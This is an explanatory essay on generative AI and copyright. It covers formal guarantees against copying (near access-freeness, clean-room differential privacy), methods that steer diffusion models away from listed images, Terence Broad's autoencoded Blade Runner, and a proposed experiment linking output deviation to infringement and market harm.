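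Even with a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰, the bound may still be meaningful for exact copies, because the researchers estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The bound is much less informative about near-copies, since every image has an enormous number of them.

Duplication is the bigger practical problem, because the guarantee fails if both halves contain the same work. If a work appears in up to m items, the developer must split the data into m + 1 parts. A photograph with 1,000 copies online could require 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data, unless the developer found all the copies and put them in the same part. The method is therefore hardest to apply to repeated works, which are also the ones models are most likely to memorise.

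The guarantee also covers only outputs. The half-data models' weights may still contain the photographs, so the guarantee would not have rebutted the Munich court's finding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics.

### Why the guarantee can still permit verbatim copying

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet the definition of near access-freeness and still let users copy its training data word for word. One problem is that the definition limits each answer separately. Suppose a safe program responds to every prompt by flipping a coin and printing 0 or 1. A second program stores a novel as binary digits and prints whichever digit the user asks for. The correct digit is never more than twice as likely as it would be from the coin, so the second program is near access-free with k equal to 1. Yet a user who asks for every digit in turn gets the whole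 novel. With a smaller k, the user can still get the novel but needs more prompts.

The other problem arises when a prompt describes a work's ideas, which anyone is free to use. Suppose a user asks for a rhyming book of advice about setting out in life, and the first half-data model always responds with Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The second model was trained without the book but gives every possible text some probability, say one in a trillion for this book.

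| | First model | Second model | Lower probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Seuss's book | 100% | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 100% |
| Any other text | 0% | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0% |

The combined model reproduces the book every time. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because k depends on the prompt when a developer combines models this way. For this prompt, k is about 40, so the upper bound on the probability of copying is 2⁴⁰ times one in a trillion. That is about 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out copying here.

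Both examples rely on models that nobody would build, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi provide some experimental evidence of the weakness too. They got a protected image generator to produce infringing pictures by prompting it repeatedly, although the protection they tested differed slightly from the original.

### Clean rooms and differential privacy

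Cohen proposes a different guarantee, based on the clean rooms that companies use for reverse engineering. In a clean room, engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. Any resemblance is then a coincidence or a result of shared ideas.

For a generative model, the clean room is a hypothetical in which the developer removed a work, and everything derived from it, before training. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would have at most a β chance of copying in the clean room has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. The guarantee covers everything the user does, including any number of prompts. Someone who pastes in a song and asks for it back gets no protection, since they would have copied it in the clean room too.

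A developer can limit the influence of any one training item with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Adding or removing an item then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring a small allowance.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if no copyrighted work lies behind more than one item in the training data. Without the allowance, the guarantee is:

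κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

If ε is 5 and N, the number of copyrighted works behind the data, is 200,000, the real risk can be about 30 million times the clean-room risk, β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% chance of copying, which would require a β of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which is too high to meet the 10% limit under the formula. A famous novelist who would accept only a one in a billion risk would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, which is far too high for the novelist, who would do better not to use the model.

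The formula overestimates the risk because it adds up the risk from every work, however irrelevant. A user who asks for a realistic picture of a bird is very unlikely to get the Cat in the Hat. The condition on the training data is a more serious obstacle. Cohen thinks a developer could check tens of thousands of items for shared sources, but calls the task hopeless for the data behind a large general model. Fine-tuning on a small, carefully checked collection is more practical, though the guarantee would not cover works the base model had already memorised.

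Some legal scholars reject this approach. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such guarantees are too strict, because they also limit the use of ideas and public-domain works, and too lenient when many items repeat the same expression. Cohen agrees that mathematics can't replace copyright law and aims only for conditions that would be enough to prevent copying. Such conditions may be stricter than necessary, but they must not be too lenient.

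### Steering away from chosen pictures

A more direct approach is to give the generator a list of pictures to avoid. *ProCreate, Don't Reproduce! Propulsive Energy Diffusion for Creative Generation* (Lu, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes a method that does this while a diffusion model removes noise. At each step, the method predicts the finished picture, finds the most similar picture on the list and adjusts the noisy picture to make the two less alike. It measures similarity with DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgments.

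The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten pictures at a time, and models readily copy when trained on so few. The eight collections included Modigliani's paintings, Burberry clothing and Frank Gehry's buildings. On nearly all of them, ProCreate produced more varied pictures than ordinary sampling or the noise-based method CADS. When prompted for a Modigliani painting of a girl in blue, it varied the faces, hair, clothes and backgrounds but kept the painter's manner. In a larger test with prompts from the training data, it replicated training images significantly less often than the unmodified model.

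The Modigliani pictures show how a generator can depart from particular works while keeping a style. Copyright roughly follows this distinction, protecting particular works but not styles, so such a departure would not help an artist who objects to imitation of her style.

*Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) puts a shield of fixed radius around each picture on the list. If the predicted picture falls inside a shield, the method, SPELL, pushes it straight out to the edge, and otherwise it changes nothing. With a radius of 5, a prediction at a distance of 3 from a protected picture moves by 2. Usually at most one shield is active at a given step, and most corrections happen early.

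Because the corrections are rare, the researchers could shield all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures at once. SPELL can also shield pictures the model has already generated, which made the output of several diffusion models more varied with little or no increase in FID, the measure of distance from real pictures. The whole distribution can therefore stay about as close to the data as before while individual outputs are kept away from chosen works.

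The shields don't completely guarantee protection, because each correction applies to the predicted picture at that step, not directly to the finished one, and is certain to work only if the shields don't overlap. Suppose two protected pictures lie at 0 and 6 on a line, each with a shield of radius 5, and the prediction is at 2. The first shield pushes it 3 to the right and the second pushes it 1 to the left, which leaves it at 4, still inside both shields.

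Choosing how to measure distance is a harder problem. If the list contains a picture of Bart Simpson on a sofa, a picture of him on the moon could be well outside the shield and still infringe. Widening the shield enough to exclude it might also exclude lawful pictures of other cartoon boys. DreamSim reflects what people notice better than a pixel comparison does, but it doesn't separate protected expression from ideas and style, which a court has to do.

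Both methods also require the developer to know which works to avoid and to store them in some form. Neither removes anything from the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without either method.

### Which departure matters for infringement?

Whether an output infringes depends on how far it is from the protected expression in a particular work. Moving the generator's whole distribution away from the training data helps only if it happens to make copies of that work less likely. It may also affect how much the generator competes with artists, which is relevant to market harm but not to whether one picture copies another.

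A developer who wants both variety and protection can combine the two kinds of control, but needs to test them together. Suppose a filter catches 95% of near-copies from either model, and the program replaces each rejected picture with a new attempt. About 0.05% of the pictures that reach users would be near-copies with the base model from the first example, and about 0.10% with the reweighted model. The reweighting that increased variety would therefore add about 500 near-copies per million pictures.

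## Would studying deviation help settle the legal and cultural questions?

Terence Broad began looking for ways to make generators depart from their training data after he trained a neural network to reconstruct Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982). The full-length result was *Blade Runner – Autoencoded* (2016). Warner Bros. objected to it, museums exhibited it, and legal scholars disagreed about whether it infringed copyright.

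### A neural network's copy of *Blade Runner*

Broad was a master's student at Goldsmiths, University of London. He told The Independent that he had spent a couple of months training the network on videos of long train journeys before he got bored and tried *Blade Runner* instead.

The network was an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It reduced each frame to 200 numbers, according to Boing Boing's *Deep learning AI "autoencodes" Blade Runner* (2016). Comparing rebuilt frames with the originals pixel by pixel tends to produce blurry pictures, so Broad and Grierson used a discriminator to compare them instead, as they explain in *Autoencoding Blade Runner*. The frames measured 256 by 144 pixels, the most that one graphics card could handle, and each pass through the film took about three days. After six passes, Broad had the network rebuild every frame and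 joined the results into a video. He later trained the network for another 20 passes to make a version for galleries.

A colour frame of that size contains 110,592 values, about 550 times as many as the 200 numbers the autoencoder kept. Those numbers therefore indicate roughly which frame to draw, and the network's weights supply most of the detail. Broad and Grierson saw this when they gave the network other pictures. It turned a black frame into a greenish haze and gave the black-and-white documentary *Man with a Movie Camera* (1929) the colours and mood of *Blade Runner*. Static scenes came out clearly because the network had seen nearly the same frame many times, while scenes with a lot of movement were barely recognisable. Broad and Grierson acknowledge that the network was overfitting, which most developers try to avoid, but they liked how the results looked.

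Warner Bros. sent the video site Vimeo a takedown notice. Quartz's *Watch this artificial neural network's trippy reconstruction of "Blade Runner"* attributes the notice to an automatic system and reports that Vimeo removed only the reconstructions. Videos that showed them side by side with real footage stayed up. Warner withdrew the notice after a Vox journalist asked about it, and the publicity made the film known internationally. The Whitney Museum's *Terence Broad, Blade Runner* (2016) lists the film in a series on experimental cinema, and Art Center Nabi in Seoul and the Barbican in London also showed it.

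Warner took no further legal action, although Broad often expected a legal threat before an exhibition. He reports that Sobel (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, predicted that an American court would probably treat the film as infringement. Another legal scholar, Andres Guadamuz, thought the film would qualify for protection as parody or pastiche under fair use or its narrower British counterpart, fair dealing.

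Sobel's prediction is understandable, because the network copied the whole film and many of the shots are recognisable. But few people would watch a hazy, low-resolution reconstruction instead of the original. Broad also had a reason to use this film in particular, since he wanted to compare a machine's memory of it with a person's. After *Warhol*, that reason would probably help him more than the reconstruction's new look.

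Broad says the experience shaped his doctoral research, in which he set out to find methods that didn't depend on other people's data or intellectual property. That research led to the network bending and training without data described earlier.

### The argument for studying deviation

Broad wanted to avoid copying, but the same methods might also help researchers study it. The argument has four premises:

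1. Imitation is a goal that developers choose, and they could choose another.
2. If researchers can control how far a generator departs from its data, they can vary its closeness to existing works and keep everything else the same.
3. They can then observe how closeness affects whether people see a copy, whether they consider a work original, and whether they buy it instead of an artist's work.
4. The findings would help courts and audiences decide where to draw lines.

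Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling make the first claim most directly, arguing that the usual training goal rewards typical outputs and that researchers should question that goal instead of only altering finished models. Broad similarly calls imitation an almost universal assumption in machine learning, and points out that the Impressionists rejected realism as the purpose of painting. The premise is sound, since several of the methods described earlier use a different goal. Researchers had also connected imitation with copying before the current lawsuits. *Music Generation by Deep Learning* (2017) lists "Creativity, versus imitation and risk of plagiarism" among the challenges for music generators.

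The second premise has some experimental support. Farnia and colleagues tested three strengths of their diversity setting on Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ, keeping each model's prompts and starting noise the same so that only the setting could cause differences. When they asked for a haute couture outfit, stronger settings changed the garment's shape, volume and material as well as its colour, but the pictures still matched the prompt.

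However, the setting controls variety, which differs from closeness to existing works, as the researchers' results for a generator of celebrity faces show. The last two columns are distances from real pictures.

| | Effective number of different pictures | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5 | 32.80 | 158.7 |
| Strongest setting | 18.6 | 29.86 | 192.1 |

At the strongest setting, the pictures are 9% closer to the data by the first distance and 21% further away by the second. A researcher who ranked the pictures' closeness by the setting alone could therefore get the order wrong. Measuring closeness directly, in more than one way, would be better.

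"Everything else" also doesn't stay the same, because a generator that departs from its data may produce worse pictures, and buyers might reject them for that reason. The second premise is therefore only partly true, and an experiment would need extra comparisons to separate the effects of closeness and quality.

Parts of the third premise also have supporters. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) recommends that developers test their systems for accidental plagiarism. Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling want scientists, designers and artists to evaluate creative generators together. Buyers are worth studying because market harm matters to fair use.

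Franceschelli and Musolesi come closest to stating the fourth premise. They expected training goals that reward novelty to produce results that "will tend to be more transformative", and thought being transformative might help make the results lawful. Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling likewise hoped that encouraging generators to extrapolate would serve "both artistic interest and copyrighting issues", but did not work out how a court would use the results.

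Franceschelli and Musolesi's legal prediction is weaker now than in 2021, because under *Warhol* a different look counts for little if the purpose stays the same. A music generator that departs from its training data may still produce songs for the same playlists. Its departure would matter to purpose only if people used the songs differently, for example in sound installations instead of on the radio. Researchers could look for such uses in an experiment, but they would not find them by measuring how far the songs are from the training data.

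### Objections about copying

Courts decide infringement by comparing particular works, but a generator can depart from its training data as a whole and still copy one work in it. Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling recognise a version of this problem when they point out that a generator could maximise its divergence from the data by producing only a few of the training examples. It could also move an output away from one example by making it match another.

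The proposed remedy is to move the generator away from one collection while keeping it close to all the others in the field. This could help the illustrator whose style a publisher wants to imitate, but it could harm other illustrators. Suppose her picture is at 0 on a line, another illustrator's is at 6, and the generator's output is at 1. Moving the output to 5 puts it much further from her picture but only one unit from the other illustrator's.

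Researchers can reply by recording the existing work closest to each output, as well as the overall distance. Evidence about a generator's whole output is also directly relevant to market dilution, if courts accept that theory. The argument for studying deviation is therefore stronger for market harm than for substantial similarity.

Studying lawful alternatives to copying is also awkward when the generator's developer may have copied works unlawfully. This problem is common because most active divergence methods start from an existing model. A base model trained on unlicensed works could make the study unlawful, or at least hard to defend to the artists it is about, even though it would not make the measurements wrong.

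Researchers could train a smaller model on works they have permission to use. Works in the public domain would be cheapest, but a study of lost sales requires living artists whose sales could fall, so the researchers would have to license pictures from working illustrators. Even then, the results might not apply to commercial generators trained on far more data.

Permission to publish the pictures would be useful too. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that the EU's research exception for text and data mining doesn't let organisations publish the works so that others can check the results. They prefer a German rule that allows researchers to share the material with a limited group. That would help scientists repeat the experiment, but the public still couldn't see what the generator had supposedly copied.

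Deviation could also disguise copying. Vice's *The Neural Net That Recreated ‘Blade Runner’* reports that many people wrongly thought Broad had found a loophole in copyright law. A developer who wanted such a loophole could alter each output just enough to get past a detector. The takedown suggests that automatic systems may be poor at detecting copying, since it removed the hazy reconstructions but not the videos containing real footage.

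An altered copy can still infringe copyright. Franceschelli and Musolesi add that a model designed to reproduce its input with only minor changes would at least partly represent the works it was trained on. Broad's autoencoder fits that description well, so a court that followed the Munich ruling might find a copy in the autoencoder's weights even if its frames were too hazy to infringe.

Researchers can also make it harder to disguise copying by steering the generator with one measure of similarity and judging the results with both a different measure and human raters. But a dishonest developer could use their findings, such as a graph of when people stop noticing a resemblance, to work out how much to alter a copy. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the overall results without the exact settings.

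### Objections about merit and payment

A novel work isn't necessarily a good one, as Jerry Saltz's review of a supposedly creative generator made clear. Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling concede that their goals might produce more diverse works "at the expense of value". They also distinguish what is new to a model from what is new to the world, and their divergence measures only the first. Broad's film shows why the difference matters. Months after finishing it, he learned that another artist, Ben Bogart, had also recreated *Blade Runner* with machine learning in 2016.

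This objection barely weakens the legal part of the argument, because copyright doesn't require novelty or merit. For the cultural part, researchers can ask experts to rate originality and quality separately. If both ratings rise with moderate deviation, that would give some support to critics who think generated art is dull because it imitates. If originality rises while quality falls, deviation alone would not be enough to improve generated art.

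Even good ratings would leave part of the cultural dispute open. Chiang, for example, objects that a prompt contains too few of the choices that make something art, and the same short prompt could still produce a more unusual picture. The experiment could measure what people value in the pictures they see, but not how much weight they should give to how someone made them.

The hardest objection is that measuring how far a generator's output departs from its training data cannot settle what authors are owed. Brauneis (2025), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, points out that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from, even though they typically don't write anything substantially similar. A novelist who buys 200 thrillers has to pay for them even if she then writes a gardening book. If developers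 should pay for the same reason, they owe payment however far their generators depart from the data.

Other views of fairness also don't depend on a work's distance from the training data. Sobel argues that fair use increasingly serves powerful firms at the expense of individual rights holders, and suggests that the problems AI creates for fair use could justify redistributive measures. Someone who accepts this might support payments to artists even if an experiment found no copying. On the other side, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that it would be unconstitutional to count market harm from non-infringing generated works just because they share a genre with the training data. If that is right, proof that such works take sales from novelists would not help them in court.

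The experiment could settle factual disagreements within these positions, but not the choice between them. Suppose it showed that buyers stopped replacing an illustrator's work with generated pictures once the pictures departed moderately from her style. That would weaken her claim for lost commissions against a developer that set its model to depart that far. It would not affect her claim to a licence fee for training on her pictures, because the developer would have copied them whichever setting it used later.

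### The experiment

One version of the experiment would start with 20 illustrators who agree to license their pictures. The researchers would train a base model on other material they had permission to use, then fine-tune it on each illustrator's work. They would write ten realistic briefs for each illustrator, such as a cover for a children's book about a lighthouse, and commission a picture from the illustrator for each one. They would also use the fine-tuned model to generate a picture for each brief at five levels of deviation, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. This would produce 1,000 generated pictures, 200 at each level.

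The researchers would first look for the training picture closest to each output. Viewers who didn't know the level of deviation would then see the two pictures together and say what, if anything, one had taken from the other. They would also see pairs of human-made pictures in a similar style, because people find some resemblance between almost any two pictures of harbours. Lawyers could assess the closest matches separately, since ordinary viewers may treat a shared style as copying.

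Two hundred pictures are enough to study borderline resemblance but not rare copying. If none of 200 independent pictures is a copy, the true rate of copying could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures with no copies among them. Researchers would therefore have to search a much larger set with software and show people only the suspicious cases.

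Next, experienced art directors and illustrators would rate the pictures for originality and quality without knowing who or what made them. Finally, publishers would choose between a generated picture and the illustrator's own, and would have to pay a realistic price for the one they chose. They would choose once without knowing which is which and once with full information. The blind choice would show whether the generated pictures can compete on looks, but an informed publisher might prefer the illustrator's picture because American copyright would probably not protect the generated one.

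To separate closeness from quality, the researchers would add a version of the base model that they had made worse without moving it away from the illustrator's style. The figures below are invented.

| | Average quality rating | Publishers choosing the generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 out of 10 | 60% |
| Base model, made worse | 6 out of 10 | 48% |
| Moderate deviation | 6 out of 10 | 40% |

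Moderate deviation reduces the generator's share by 20 percentage points. The worse base model reduces it by 12 points at the same quality rating, so only the other eight appear to come from departing from her style. Without the middle row, the researchers would have attributed all 20 points to deviation, more than twice its apparent effect on substitution.

They would also need a model that had never been trained on the illustrator's pictures. Judge Chhabria wanted to know how much harm comes from using unlicensed works, while varying deviation shows how much comes from producing similar ones. These amounts could differ greatly. If she lost nearly as many commissions to a generator trained without her pictures, using her work caused little of the loss, even if a strong deviation setting would have prevented it.

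Existing studies cover several parts of this experiment.

| Part | What researchers have done | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Several levels of deviation | Farnia and colleagues varied one setting with the same prompts and noise | They relied on automatic measures and sample pictures |
| Blind similarity judgements | Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers which passage was closer to an author's style | They compared models with writers, not levels of deviation, and asked about style instead of copying |
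| Expert ratings | Elgammal and colleagues asked art history students to compare pictures made with and without a penalty for familiar styles | They compared only two versions, and one was much more abstract |
| Buyers' choices | Chakrabarty and colleagues compared readers' preferences and the cost of producing text | Nobody had to buy anything |

The automatic parts are now fairly easy to repeat. The commissions would be the most expensive part, since 200 at $500 each would cost $100,000, not including the judges' pay.

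A cheaper study could show art buyers the generated pictures at each level of deviation and ask whose work they resemble. Such recognition matters to the artists suing Midjourney over trade dress, who have to prove that buyers associate a particular look with a particular artist. If most buyers named the right illustrator at every level, the setting would have changed the pictures without removing the resemblance she objects to. If they stopped naming her at the second level, a developer would have a practical way to avoid imitating her, though she could still object to the developer training on her pictures.
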